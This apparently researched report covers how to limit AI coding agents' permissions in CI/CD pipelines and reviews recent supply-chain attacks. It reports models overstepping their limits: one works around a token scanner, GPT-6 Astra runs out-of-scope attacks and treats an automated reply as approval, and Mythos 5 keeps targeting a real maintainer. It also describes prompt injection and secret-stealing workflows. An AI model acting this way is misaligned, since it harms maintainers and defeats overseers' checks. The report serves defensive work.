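The same model once tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt. The model worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI says each step in such a sequence can look acceptable when the overall result is not, so it added a monitor that examines the whole session and can pause it for the user to review.

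OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember improved their behaviour. Agents may therefore sometimes break instructions by mistake, because they have lost track of them. Forgetting can't explain the scanner case, where the model knowingly got around a restriction.

### Does it help to state the limits?

AISI later tested this in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities, argued against accurate security reviews and delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects. Its cyber classifiers were off.

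AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local parts of the environment. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target. An overly broad reading of the task could explain Astra's behavior in the first version of the test, but that explanation is much weaker for the second, because the instructions listed what the model could attack.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An agent in an unattended pipeline could make the same mistake if the pipeline answers its questions with a standard message. Asking for permission helps only if a person answers or if the agent can't proceed without approval.

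The main weakness of the test is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour in response. The results also appear to conflict with OpenAI's own evaluations, which found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results could be right, because AISI tested a narrow kind of behaviour and OpenAI's finding covers a broader set of tests. A model can improve on average while getting worse in one situation. OpenAI later revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

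AISI also tested whether more information would have stopped Mythos 5 from targeting the real maintainer. Researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This didn't reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often wrote that an attack would be harmful and then proceeded.

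Models differ considerably here. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports a separate analysis in which Anthropic replayed the session from a particular point. Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The replays began partway through a session that had gone wrong, so the 83% figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would get into that position.

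Newer models may fail less often, but they still fail. In Anthropic's simulated version of the package incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation, partly because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

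### How far do these cases apply to pipelines?

Most of these cases come from evaluations, and none took place in a production pipeline. The Anthropic and AISI tests asked models to break into something, so an attack extended the assigned task. An agent asked to repair a failing build has not been told to break into anything. The tests also ran without safeguards that released models normally have. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and says that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

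In another respect, the tests made harm more difficult, because the agents had to register accounts, steal logins or persuade a maintainer before they could affect anyone's software. An agent in a pipeline may already hold a token that can push code or a cloud key that can replace the running service. It could do serious damage in a single step, without deceiving anyone or needing a maintainer's approval.

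OpenAI's cases are the closest to everyday development, because the model was doing research and programming tasks and nobody had asked it to attack anything. But the model was unreleased and in limited internal use, and OpenAI selected the examples, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often a commercial coding agent would ignore its operator.

There is therefore good evidence that agents can exceed or disregard their instructions without an attacker's help, but poor evidence on how often this would happen in a pipeline. The possibility alone affects how a team uses instructions, because telling an agent not to deploy to production may make a deployment less likely but doesn't remove its ability to deploy. If the agent holds the production key, the cloud provider will accept its request regardless of what was in the prompt.

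## Whose identity and permissions should an agent use?

A prompt can't reliably stop an agent from using a permission it has, so the limits have to come from the account it runs under. An organisation can let the agent act as the developer who started it, give it its own account, or use a combined identity that identifies both the developer and the agent. The choice affects what the agent can access, what the audit log records, what an administrator can revoke and who is responsible for the agent's actions.

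### Acting as the developer

An agent on a developer's machine usually uses her identity and permissions. This takes no setup, and the agent can't do anything on the platform that she couldn't do herself. But if she can delete the production database, so can the agent, even when she has only asked it to fix a typo.

When an agent uses a developer's identity, the platform attributes its actions to her, so the audit log doesn't show whether she typed a command herself. The organisation will probably hold her responsible for the result. That is reasonable if she was supervising the agent, but the log doesn't show whether she was.

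If an agent uses a developer's identity, an administrator who needs to stop it may have to revoke a login that the developer's other tools also use. If the developer created a separate token for the agent, the administrator can revoke that token alone, but an agent on her machine may be able to read her other credentials. One advantage of using her identity is that closing her account when she leaves the company also cuts off the agent.

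BlueFlag Security, which sells software for governing agents, claimed in November 2026 that most developer identities used by agents have administrator permissions and that nobody monitors them. According to Help Net Security's *BlueFlag Security adds controls for AI agents working under developer identities*, the company also says 83% of organisations run coding agents that no one formally approved. These figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the announcement gives no sample size or method and BlueFlag benefits if customers find them alarming.

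### An account of its own

An agent can instead have a service account, so its commits and comments appear under its own name. An administrator can then disable the agent without affecting anyone's login.

The log may still not show who asked for an action. Suppose twenty developers send requests to the same agent through a chat channel. After a bad deployment, the log shows only the agent's account, so the team has to search the chat to find who requested the deployment. Disabling the account stops the agent for all twenty developers. If the developer who set up the agent leaves, the agent keeps working with the same access. The organisation therefore needs to make someone responsible for the account and decide how far that person is responsible for other people's requests.

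Glean, which makes AI assistants for companies, recommends a dedicated service account for its GitLab integration, with the lowest role that supports the task. It also instructs the agent not to merge changes, force-push or delete projects unless the user explicitly asks. The limited role is a stronger protection than this instruction.

In November 2025, GitHub began letting organisations use its Copilot agent, which also has its own account, without turning on GitHub Actions (GitHub, 2025). Administrators therefore can't assume that keeping Actions off keeps the agent out.

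### The confused deputy

Suppose a contractor can push code but can't deploy it, while the team's agent can do both. The contractor asks the agent to deploy his branch so he can check a change. The request comes from the agent's account, which has permission, so the deployment service puts the contractor's code into production even though he isn't allowed to deploy it.

This is a case of the confused deputy problem, which the programmer Norm Hardy named in a 1988 article about a compiler that could write to the directory that held its owner's billing records. A user without access to the billing file told the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

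Nobody stole a credential in either case, and the contractor may not know he did anything wrong. The deployment service can't correct the mistake because the request identifies only the agent. The team could tell the agent to check each requester's permissions first, but that would leave the decision to the model, and a persuasive message might change its answer.

### The overlap of three permission lists

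A more dependable remedy is for the platform to check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's. It can also limit the agent to what the task requires:

**effective permissions = requester's ∩ agent's ∩ task's**

The symbol ∩ means that only permissions on every list remain. Suppose the contractor now asks the agent to fix a failing test, and the lists are as follows:

- **Contractor:** read code, push to feature branches, delete feature branches, open pull requests, read confidential issues.
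- **Agent:** read code, push to feature branches, delete feature branches, open pull requests, deploy to production.
- **Task:** read code, push to feature branches, open pull requests.

The agent can read code, push to feature branches and open pull requests. It can't deploy for the contractor because he doesn't have that permission. It can't read confidential issues, although he can. Both may delete feature branches, but fixing a test doesn't require this, so the agent can't do it during the task. Without the task's permission list, the agent could delete a colleague's branch while tidying up.

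The task's list of permissions is the hardest to write. The other two lists come from roles that already exist, but someone has to decide which permissions "find out why the tests fail" requires before anyone knows why they fail. The list has to be long enough for the agent to finish the task but short enough to add meaningful protection. Letting the agent request more permissions as it works would help only if something other than the agent decides whether to grant them. Fixed lists are more practical for repetitive jobs, such as labelling issues or updating dependencies.

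In *What is composite identity for agents?*, Sullivan includes the task in the identity itself, along with the person, the agent and the client program, so every later permission check and log entry depends on all four. Sullivan works for Speakeasy, a software vendor, and the article offers a definition rather than evidence that existing products work this way.

### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab's version combines the identities of the requester and the agent. When it introduced the idea, GitLab (2025) said it would deny access if either of them lacked it. For example, an agent with access to a project would be denied if the person instructing it didn't also have access.

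According to GitLab's current user documentation, *Composite identity*, each agent has a service account with the Developer role. When someone starts the agent, GitLab issues a token that belongs to the service account but also carries the person's user ID. The agent then gets the more restrictive of the two roles, so it works as a Developer even when a Maintainer, who has more privileges, starts it.

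RFC 8693, the 2020 Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for exchanging one token for another, had already described tokens that name two parties. It distinguishes impersonation, where a service can't tell the program from the user, from delegation, where the token identifies both. But the standard doesn't require a service to limit the program to permissions that both parties have, so a company could record who asked for each action and still have a confused deputy.

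With GitLab's combined identity, an administrator can stop the agent for one person or for everyone. Removing a developer from a project stops the agent from working there on her behalf, while her colleagues can keep using it. Removing the service account from the project stops the agent for everyone there.

Since GitLab 19.3, audit events for the agent's actions have recorded the service account as acting "on behalf of" the person, according to GitLab's developer guide *Composite Identity*. But no single log covers everything the agent does. Audit events for API requests cover GitLab's REST interface, but not GraphQL requests or Git operations such as cloning a repository. To find out whether the agent copied a project's code, an investigator has to read the job logs, which record the commands it ran. GitLab also deletes its records of agent sessions after a retention period.

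### Who counts as the author?

When a developer asks an agent for a change, GitLab always makes the developer the author of the merge request. By default, GitLab doesn't let authors approve their own merge requests. If the agent's service account were listed as the author instead, the developer could approve the change they had asked for.

Git also records an author and a committer for each commit. When the agent pushes a commit, GitLab lists the agent as the author, since it produced the change, and the developer as the committer. A project can also bar committers from approving a merge request, which stops the developer from approving it even if someone else opened it.

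GitLab reasons that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing it yourself. This is a sensible rule for approvals but a less convincing account of who made the decision. If an agent follows an instruction injected into an issue and adds a backdoor, the developer counts as the author under this rule, even though she never requested the change. She may be at fault for not checking it, but that is different from choosing it.

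GitLab described the service account as the primary author and the person as the secondary author in early documentation for its integration with Amazon Q, an AI assistant. The current documentation reverses these roles.

When an agent runs on a schedule, it has no human requester. GitLab runs it under a dedicated service account, whose role is the only limit on what the agent can do. That account is also the author and committer of the agent's changes, so a rule against self-approval would not by itself stop the person who set up the schedule from approving them. Composite identity also doesn't cover Agentic Chat, the assistant in GitLab's web interface and code editors.

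Even where the combined identity applies, every service along the way has to preserve it. GitLab's *Fix composite identity support for dependency proxy access* describes a failure to do so. When the agent exchanged its token for a short-lived one to download a software image, the new token carried only a single user ID. It therefore lost the link between the person and the service account, which was one of two reasons GitLab refused the download. The refusal was inconvenient but safe. If a service instead ignored the missing link and used the agent's permissions alone, the confused deputy problem would return, and it would be harder to notice because nothing would stop working.

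### An injected action inside the overlap

The intersection doesn't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the agent is supposed to have. In the failing-test example, suppose a stranger reported the failure in an issue and included an instruction to weaken a login check. The agent reads the code, pushes the test fix and the weaker check to a feature branch, and opens a pull request. All three lists permit these actions, so the platform allows them, and a combined audit log would correctly record that the agent acted on the contractor's behalf.

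The overlap can also be larger than the requester expects. A GitLab agent can access every project that the person can access and that its service account has joined, even if the person has never used the agent there. Suppose a maintainer asks the agent to answer an issue on a public project, and the issue contains hostile text. If the agent can also access one of her private projects, the text might cause it to copy private code into its public reply. The two-party check doesn't prevent this leak, because both the maintainer and the agent are allowed to read the private project and post the reply, but a task list that named only the public project would prevent it.

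Limiting an agent to the requester's permissions gives the least protection when the requester has broad access. GitLab acknowledges that for administrators and owners of a top-level group, the service account's memberships determine which projects the agent can reach. To keep strangers out, teams often let only trusted members start an agent, but trusted members tend to have the most permissions. Both measures are worthwhile, but restricting who can start an agent makes limiting it to the requester's permissions less useful.

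Some GitLab projects have a setting that prevents anyone from adding members, so an agent's service account couldn't join and its sessions failed. GitLab's *Composite identity should work on projects where project members cannot be added* proposes exempting these accounts from the setting, on the grounds that the account is "a constrained proxy for an already-authorized human, not a new actor". That is true of permissions, because adding the account doesn't let any new person use the project. But the agent does create a new way to influence the project, since a stranger who writes an issue may be able to give it instructions, which they couldn't do with the developer's own account.

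The formula could also cover whoever wrote the text an agent reads. Once the agent had read a stranger's issue, it would lose any permission the stranger didn't have. Computer security has an old rule like this, the low-water-mark policy, under which a program becomes less trusted after it reads less trusted data. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the agent from pushing the hostile change to the project, but it would also block legitimate fixes for bugs that outsiders reported, which many projects want agents to make.

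### Rules on who can start a workflow

An agent's push may start a workflow that holds other credentials, so the agent's own permissions don't fully determine what it can cause. In its March 2026 security roadmap for Actions, GitHub announced rules for separating permission to write code from permission to start workflows.

With GitHub's workflow execution protections, an administrator lists permitted actors and events, and GitHub checks the list before a workflow runs. Actor rules can cover individual users, repository roles or automated accounts such as Copilot. Event rules cover triggers such as `push`, `pull_request_target` and `workflow_dispatch`, which starts a workflow manually. For example, a team could allow only maintainers to start a workflow manually.

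The rules address a weakness in how GitHub chose workflow files. GitHub explains that a workflow ran from the file in the commit that triggered it, so an attacker with access to the repository could change the file to run malicious code. An agent compromised by prompt injection could do the same. If the rules exclude the agent, it can still push the altered file, but its push won't start the workflow.

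GitHub kept to its schedule for these rules. The roadmap aimed for a public preview in three to six months and general availability in six. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) reports that the preview began on 18 June and the feature became generally available on 17 September. By then, administrators could also apply rules to specific workflow files, so a team can reserve its deployment workflow for a named group and let every contributor start the tests. GitHub also added an API for managing the rules and reports on what they block.

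The default block on `pull_request_target`, scheduled for 2 December, uses the same feature. GitHub first planned two-hour trials on 9 and 16 November, during which affected workflows would fail with an error message. Maintainers who depend on the event can allow it for specific workflow files.

Apart from that block, the new rules protect only organisations that set them up. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, notes that many of GitHub's recent protections are optional for existing organisations. When GitHub made the default repository token read-only in February 2023, it also did so only for new organisations and repositories. This avoids breaking existing workflows but leaves them exposed.

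An administrator can first run the rules in evaluate mode, which reports what they would block without blocking it. Smith says GitHub's documentation lists this mode as a feature of Enterprise Cloud, its plan for large organisations. Smaller teams may therefore have to find out what a rule breaks by enforcing it.

Actor rules work best when agents have their own identities. GitHub can match a rule for Copilot to Copilot's account, but if an agent uses a developer's login, GitHub applies the developer's rules. A company could exclude every agent it knows about, and agents could still start deployments from developers' laptops.

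The rules also check who caused an event, not who wrote the text involved, so a rule that allowed only project members to start workflows would still let a maintainer start the agent on a stranger's hostile issue. At Cline, such a rule would have prevented the stranger's issue from starting the agent. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, a central policy can override a single misconfigured workflow file, so the rule would have applied even though the maintainers had relaxed the agent's own caller check. But they had relaxed that check so that the agent could answer strangers, and they would probably have made an exception to the rule for the same reason.

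A permitted person can also start a workflow that an excluded agent has altered. Suppose Copilot changes a workflow file on a feature branch, and the actor rule stops its push from starting the workflow. A maintainer then pushes a spelling correction to that branch. Her commit includes Copilot's version of the file, and GitHub runs it because she is on the list.

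## Do narrower and shorter-lived credentials limit the damage?

Rules about accounts and triggers sometimes fail. The damage an agent or a thief can then do with a credential depends on its scope, meaning the resources and operations it covers, and on its lifetime. The two limits work separately. A key that can only upload images to one storage folder is a minor risk even if it never expires. An agent with an administrator's session has plenty of time to delete the company's database, even if the session ends after an hour.

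### Permissions on the repository token

A workflow author can narrow the repository token with a `permissions` key. For an agent that reviews pull requests, the key might grant read access to the code and write access to pull requests. GitHub then withholds every permission the author hasn't listed, so the agent can comment on a change but can't push one. According to Houwing, Actions originally gave every workflow a token that could read and write almost everything in the repository. GitHub added the key in 2021, but workflows in older organisations may still get the broad token if they omit it.

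GitHub has kept adding finer permissions, including one that lets a job read Dependabot's alerts but not change them (GitHub, 2026). GitHub also now lets workflows run Copilot's command-line agent with the repository token, so maintainers no longer have to store a broader, longer-lived personal access token for it. GitLab now lets users limit their personal tokens to particular projects, groups and operations.

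These permissions are granted by kind of operation, not for individual objects. An agent with write access to issues can edit every issue in the repository, including those it was not asked to sort. If it can write to the repository's contents, it can push to any branch that no other rule protects.

GitHub doesn't let the repository token change workflow files, whatever its permissions. An agent that holds only this token can't add a workflow, though it may be able to edit a script that an existing workflow runs later. An agent on a developer's machine often has a personal token without this restriction.

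### From write access to stored secrets

The `permissions` key doesn't limit access to stored secrets. On GitHub, any workflow in a repository can normally read any secret that maintainers have stored for the whole repository. Someone who can push a workflow file can therefore write one that reads them all, even though GitHub's settings pages never display the values.

Attackers did this in autumn 2026 in a campaign that Wiz calls Gheist, which involved more than 850 compromised GitHub accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026), the campaign's tool uses a stolen token to visit every repository the token can open, and adds a branch with a small workflow that prints the repository's secrets into the run's log. GitHub hides a secret in logs only if it appears exactly as stored, so the workflow encodes each one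 first. The tool then downloads the log and deletes the run seconds later.

GhostAction, a campaign that GitGuardian discovered in September 2025, works in much the same way. On 8 October 2026, two accounts pushed a new version of its workflow to hundreds of repositories they had permission to modify, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*. The workflow was disguised as a security audit. It also searched each repository's full Git history, where credentials remain readable after developers delete them from the current files.

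Since 28 July, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. The hold doesn't cover private repositories, and Wiz saw Gheist's workflows run in private ones. The secrets at risk included some that maintainers had assigned to an environment, a named deployment target such as production. An environment can restrict which branches use its secrets or require a reviewer's approval, but these rules are optional, and without them a planted workflow can get the secrets just by naming the environment.

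### What had shipped by December 2026

In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub proposed scoped secrets, which a maintainer could bind to a branch, environment, workflow or reusable workflow. GitHub would give each secret only to matching jobs. If a maintainer had bound a deployment key to the main branch, a workflow on one of Gheist's new branches couldn't have read it.

GitHub said modified or unexpected workflows would receive no credentials, but this would depend on how a maintainer set the scope. If the scope named only the deployment workflow's path, an agent could edit the file at that path on another branch, and the edited workflow would still match the scope. Naming the branch too would prevent this, as long as the agent couldn't push to that branch.

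GitHub also planned to separate secret management from write access. Under the existing rules, an agent that can write to a repository can also add or replace its secrets, for example by swapping the company's cloud key for an attacker's. The change would limit this to administrators and people with a dedicated role. But the agent could still write a workflow that uses a secret, so the change would protect secrets from tampering more than from theft.

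| Control | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GitHub: permissions on the repository token | Available since 2021. Read-only by default for organisations and repositories created since February 2023 |
| GitHub: custom role that can manage secrets | Available since June 2025 |
| GitHub: write access no longer includes managing secrets | Planned for June to September 2026. Release unconfirmed |
| GitHub: scoped secrets | Planned for general release around September 2026. Release unconfirmed |
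| GitLab: secrets limited by branch and environment | Available to paying customers since October 2026 |

The custom role came from an earlier release, when GitHub (2025) let organisations build roles with specific Actions permissions. It can let someone manage secrets, but it doesn't take that right away from people with write access. GitHub was on time in releasing the roadmap's rules on who can start a workflow, so the secrets features plausibly followed, but a team should confirm that its GitHub plan has them before relying on them.

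GitLab's version is easier to assess because it is already a commercial product. According to GitLab (2026), a job must declare each secret it needs, and a rule can require both a protected branch and a production environment before the job receives it. The job fetches the secret with a short-lived token tied to its own identity. If a job runs a malicious dependency, the attacker can get only the secrets that the job declared and was allowed to read. GitLab advises security teams to assume that an agent will use any credential its job can reach. This is sensible because the secret is still stored in a file on the runner during the job.

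### Identity federation, step by step

A scoped secret is still a stored secret, and it usually works until someone replaces it. Identity federation removes the stored cloud key. GitHub introduced it for cloud deployments in 2021, using the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. When the company from the earlier example deploys its web service, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The workflow file gives the deployment job permission to request an identity token. This permission doesn't let the job write to anything.
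2. The job requests the token, and GitHub returns a signed statement about the job. The statement consists of claims, such as the repository, the branch, the workflow file, the event that started the run and the environment, if the job uses one. Another claim names the service that the statement is for. The statement expires within minutes.
3. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider and asks for a particular role, which is a set of permissions in the company's cloud account.
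4. The provider checks GitHub's signature with GitHub's public key, then compares the claims with the role's trust policy. This policy is the company's list of conditions for using the role.
5. If the claims match, the provider issues a temporary credential with the role's permissions, often for one hour.

The company controls a credential's scope through the trust policy, which determines which jobs can get the credential, and the role's permissions, which determine what a job can do with it. A team could let an agent investigate failed deployments under a role that can only read logs, and allow only a different job to use the role that can replace the running service.

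A loose trust policy can undo much of the benefit. In words, two policies for the deployment role might read:

- **Loose:** accept any job from the web service's repository.
- **Strict:** accept a job from the web service's repository only if it runs in the production environment. (The company separately limits that environment to the main branch and requires a reviewer's approval.)

Suppose an agent has a token that lets it push workflow files to feature branches. Under the loose policy, it can add a workflow that requests the deployment role, and the cloud provider will grant it because the statement correctly lists the right repository for the job. Under the strict policy, the job would have to specify the production environment, and GitHub would block it from running there from a feature branch.

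Gheist shows that loose policies exist in practice. According to Help Net Security, AWS logs recorded victims' own workflows running on the attackers' branches and obtaining AWS roles. Those roles' trust policies must have accepted branches the attackers had just created. Hours later, someone used cloud credentials from the same organisation to list its stored secrets, though Wiz doesn't say how they got those credentials.

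Even a strict policy checks only where a job comes from. If the maintainers merge a hostile change to the deployment script, or run an agent that can be manipulated inside the production job, the job's claims will still match the policy and the cloud provider will issue the credential.

### The same exchange for package registries

Trusted publishing applies identity federation to package registries such as PyPI and npm. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow file can publish a package. When the release job runs, it presents GitHub's signed statement, and the registry gives the job a short-lived credential to upload the package. The project no longer has to store a publishing token that an agent or a malicious dependency could copy.

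Maintainers can also set up trusted publishing loosely or strictly. On PyPI, a maintainer names the repository and the workflow file and can add an environment, but can't name a branch. Without an environment, someone who can push to even one branch may be able to change the release workflow there and publish from it. Adding an environment that accepts only the main branch or protected release tags prevents this.

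Turning on trusted publishing doesn't revoke the project's old tokens. Anyone holding a token that is still valid can publish without going through the release workflow, as happened at Cline after its team deleted the wrong token. Maintainers need to revoke the old tokens and, where the registry allows it, turn off publishing with tokens.

### How long is a stolen credential useful?

The benefit of a short lifetime can be expressed as an exposure window, the time an attacker has left once misuse begins:

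**exposure window = lifetime after the leak − time to first misuse**

A leaked stored secret that doesn't expire remains usable until its owner revokes it. GitHub says manual revocation takes around 40 days on average, and more than 90 days for roughly one exposed secret in five, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push*. These slow cases raise the average, since the other four fifths must average at most about 27.5 days for the overall average to be 40.

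A case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026 shows how quickly an attacker can misuse a leaked credential. The attacker's AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found an application's secret, and used it to sign in to Microsoft's identity service. Five minutes after the search started, the agent began copying data from Azure Key Vault, where companies keep keys and passwords. According to GitGuardian's article *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, published by Help Net Security, a batch of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of an interface, but the agent corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

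GitGuardian says the agent ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. But Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed the five-minute case to agentic software in general, without naming ARTEX. The timing is the same in both accounts.

| Credential | Stops working after | First misuse after | Exposure window |
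|---|---|---|---|
| Secret revoked by hand | 40 days | 5 minutes | 39 days, 23 hours, 55 minutes |
| One-hour token | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 55 minutes |

A leaked stored secret stays usable about a thousand times longer than a leaked token, which expires on its own. The secret keeps working until someone notices the leak and acts on it.

The comparison assumes that the attacker starts searching as soon as the credential leaks, because the five minutes in Microsoft's case ran from the start of the search. A later search would favour the token even more. Suppose an attacker searches once a day, at a random time. A one-hour token would still work five minutes into the search only if the search began within 55 minutes of the leak, which has a probability of about 4%. A secret that takes 40 days to revoke would almost certainly still work. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets,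 retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026.

The attack on Trivy, a widely used security scanner made by Aqua Security, shows what can happen when old credentials remain valid after a theft. In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked the workflows of several open-source projects and stole a personal access token from Trivy by exploiting a `pull_request_target` workflow. Aqua replaced its credentials but didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. It later said the attacker may have used a still-valid token to collect the replacements. On 19 March, about three weeks after the first theft, attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected most of the version tags of its GitHub action to code that stole credentials. GitHub cites the attack on this action as evidence that attackers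 now target CI/CD automation itself.

If Trivy's workflow had used only tokens that expired within hours, whoever stole the credentials in February would have had to break in again before the March attack. Aqua's account also shows that the window can be longer than 40 days, because an attacker who can still log in while the owner is issuing new credentials may get those too.

### An hour is often enough

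In Microsoft's case, a one-hour token would still have had 55 minutes left once the agent had started copying data, so the agent could have finished well before the token expired.

Malicious code inside a job needs even less time, because the credentials are already there. In May 2026, attackers moved every version tag of `actions-cool/issues-helper`, a popular GitHub action, to malicious code. According to The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026), the code read credentials from the memory of the runner process and sent them to the attackers' server. Any workflow that referred to the action by its version tag ran this code the next time it started. Short credential lifetimes don't prevent repeated theft, because each new run gives the attacker a new credential.

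An attacker's access can also last longer than the stated lifetime of a job's credentials. An attacker who controls a job on a GitHub-hosted runner can keep it running for up to six hours. If the job has permission to request identity tokens, the attacker can keep requesting them and exchanging them for new one-hour cloud credentials.

Short lifetimes are most useful against credentials that someone copies and uses later. They help less when an agent follows injected text or misunderstands its task, because it may misuse its own credential seconds after the platform issues it. To limit that damage, the team has to narrow the credential's scope or keep the credential out of the agent's reach.

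### A temporary credential can create a permanent one

Expiry also does little to limit the damage if the holder can use the credential to create a longer-lived one. In the wfx-loot campaign, which began on 10 November 2026, attackers used a script that tried to do this on three clouds.

The attackers had stolen access to 4,837 GitHub accounts and used them to open harmless pull requests in 61,764 repositories to find out where they could write. About a sixth of the pull requests went to repositories that the account didn't own but could reach as a collaborator or organisation member. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* reports that some of the stolen tokens had been issued to the GitHub app of Fly.io, a hosting company. Developers had given Fly.io access to their code, and the tokens let the attackers act as those developers.

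The attackers added a shell script of about 1,500 lines to repositories they could write to, placing it in an existing workflow, a new one, or a step that runs when npm installs packages. Aikido confirmed that the script had run and sent out credentials in at least 1,835 repositories, and Cybernews gives a later count of about 1,970. Both counts include only publicly visible cases.

The script could exchange a job's OIDC token for temporary sessions on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, according to TecnoAndroid's *GitHub, 4.837 account violati per rubare segreti e chiavi cloud*. If those sessions had enough permissions, it then tried to make the access last. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* describes three methods:

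- It created AWS access keys, which work until someone deletes them.
- It rewrote the trust policy of an AWS role to accept any AWS account, so the attackers could use the role from an account of their own.
- It added federated credentials to Azure applications, so workflows in the compromised repository could continue to sign in.

The last two methods leave no secret for the victim to replace. In Azure, the attackers used identity federation as a back door by changing which jobs the cloud trusts. Even if the victim replaced every token and password, the compromised repository would still get new credentials. To remove the access, the victim has to inspect every cloud account that the affected workflows could reach and undo each change. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* also describes malware changing AWS and Azure settings to survive rotation, but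 none of these reports gives the number of victims for whom this worked.

Attackers who used AI agents have done something similar. In one case, they added credentials to an application and then gave it the Global Administrator role, one of the most powerful in Microsoft's cloud, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese summary of Microsoft's findings on ARTEX.

A shorter session would make little difference here, since creating a key takes a single request. It is better to deny the deployment role permission to create keys, change trust policies or assign roles. This is easy for a job that only deploys new versions of a web service, but harder for pipelines that also set up cloud infrastructure, because that work includes creating roles. Teams with such pipelines can put identity changes in a separate job that an agent can't start or edit, and set an alert for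 any made outside it.

### A malicious release with valid provenance

Missing provenance can reveal that someone uploaded a package from outside the project's pipeline, as happened with Cline. But if attackers take over the pipeline itself, it will publish their package with valid provenance.

This happened in December 2024 to Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library. Houwing recounts that attackers injected a script through a pull request's branch name to run code and poison the project's build cache. The release workflow then restored the poisoned files and built two releases containing a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency.

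Ultralytics used trusted publishing, and the provenance on those two releases correctly named the project's repository and release workflow, because that workflow had built them. A user who checked the signature would have learned where the package came from, but not that the workflow had used poisoned files. The attackers later uploaded two more malicious releases with an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked. Those releases had no provenance, which could have served as a warning.

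The short-lived publishing credential worked as designed in the first two releases. The attackers had already changed what the release job would build, so they didn't need to steal the credential.

Some packages reach users without any publishing credential. In the wfx-loot campaign, automatic publishing carried the attackers' changes into one package on Packagist, a PHP registry, and one Go module. The Go module's malicious code was in a workflow file that Go builds never run. Aikido advises treating any machine that installed or opened the Packagist package as compromised.

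### Which attackers used AI agents?

Most of these attackers probably didn't need one. The table distinguishes what investigators observed from what an attacker claimed.

| Attack | Did an AI agent carry it out? |
|---|---|
| Theft from Azure Key Vault, November 2026 | Yes, according to Microsoft. Accounts differ on whether it ran on ARTEX |
| hackerbot-claw, February 2026 | Probably. The account described itself as an autonomous AI agent |
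| Malicious Trivy release, March 2026 | None reported |
| Gheist, GhostAction and wfx-loot, autumn 2026 | None reported. All three used automated tools |
| `actions-cool/issues-helper`, May 2026 | None reported |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | None reported |

Attackers probably got into Cline by hijacking an agent in its own pipeline, but they did not get in that way in any of these cases. The three autumn campaigns still matter to teams that use agents, because the attackers started with permission to push code, which many agents also have. A hijacked agent with a developer's token could push the same workflow that Gheist's tool pushed, and GitHub would be no more likely to reject it.

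AI agents mainly seem to make attacks faster and easier to run. GitGuardian tested this by running the agent ARTEX on a simulated repository with nine credentials, some of them in old commits or on side branches. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It started looking within 13 seconds, even when it was told only to do a general security assessment. The model declined to use the credentials, so the test measured discovery, not the damage that could follow.

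Attackers can also move this quickly when they get in other ways. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that a group using ARTEX to guess passwords went from choosing a target to privileged access in less than three hours. That attack produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, which a security team could have noticed. A leaked secret gives less warning because the attacker's first sign-in succeeds and looks like normal application activity.

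Few teams could investigate such a sign-in and revoke the secret by hand within five minutes. Some service providers already revoke a credential automatically when GitHub reports that it has leaked, which shortens its life without any change to the pipeline. GitHub also blocks about 30% of newly detected secrets before they enter a repository's history, but it detects the other 70% only after they are exposed. Many repository owners were much slower to respond in October and November. Aikido found more than 100 repositories where GhostAction's malicious workflow was still in place when wfx-loot's attackers inserted their own script into it.

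## Can an agent work in a runner without holding any secret?

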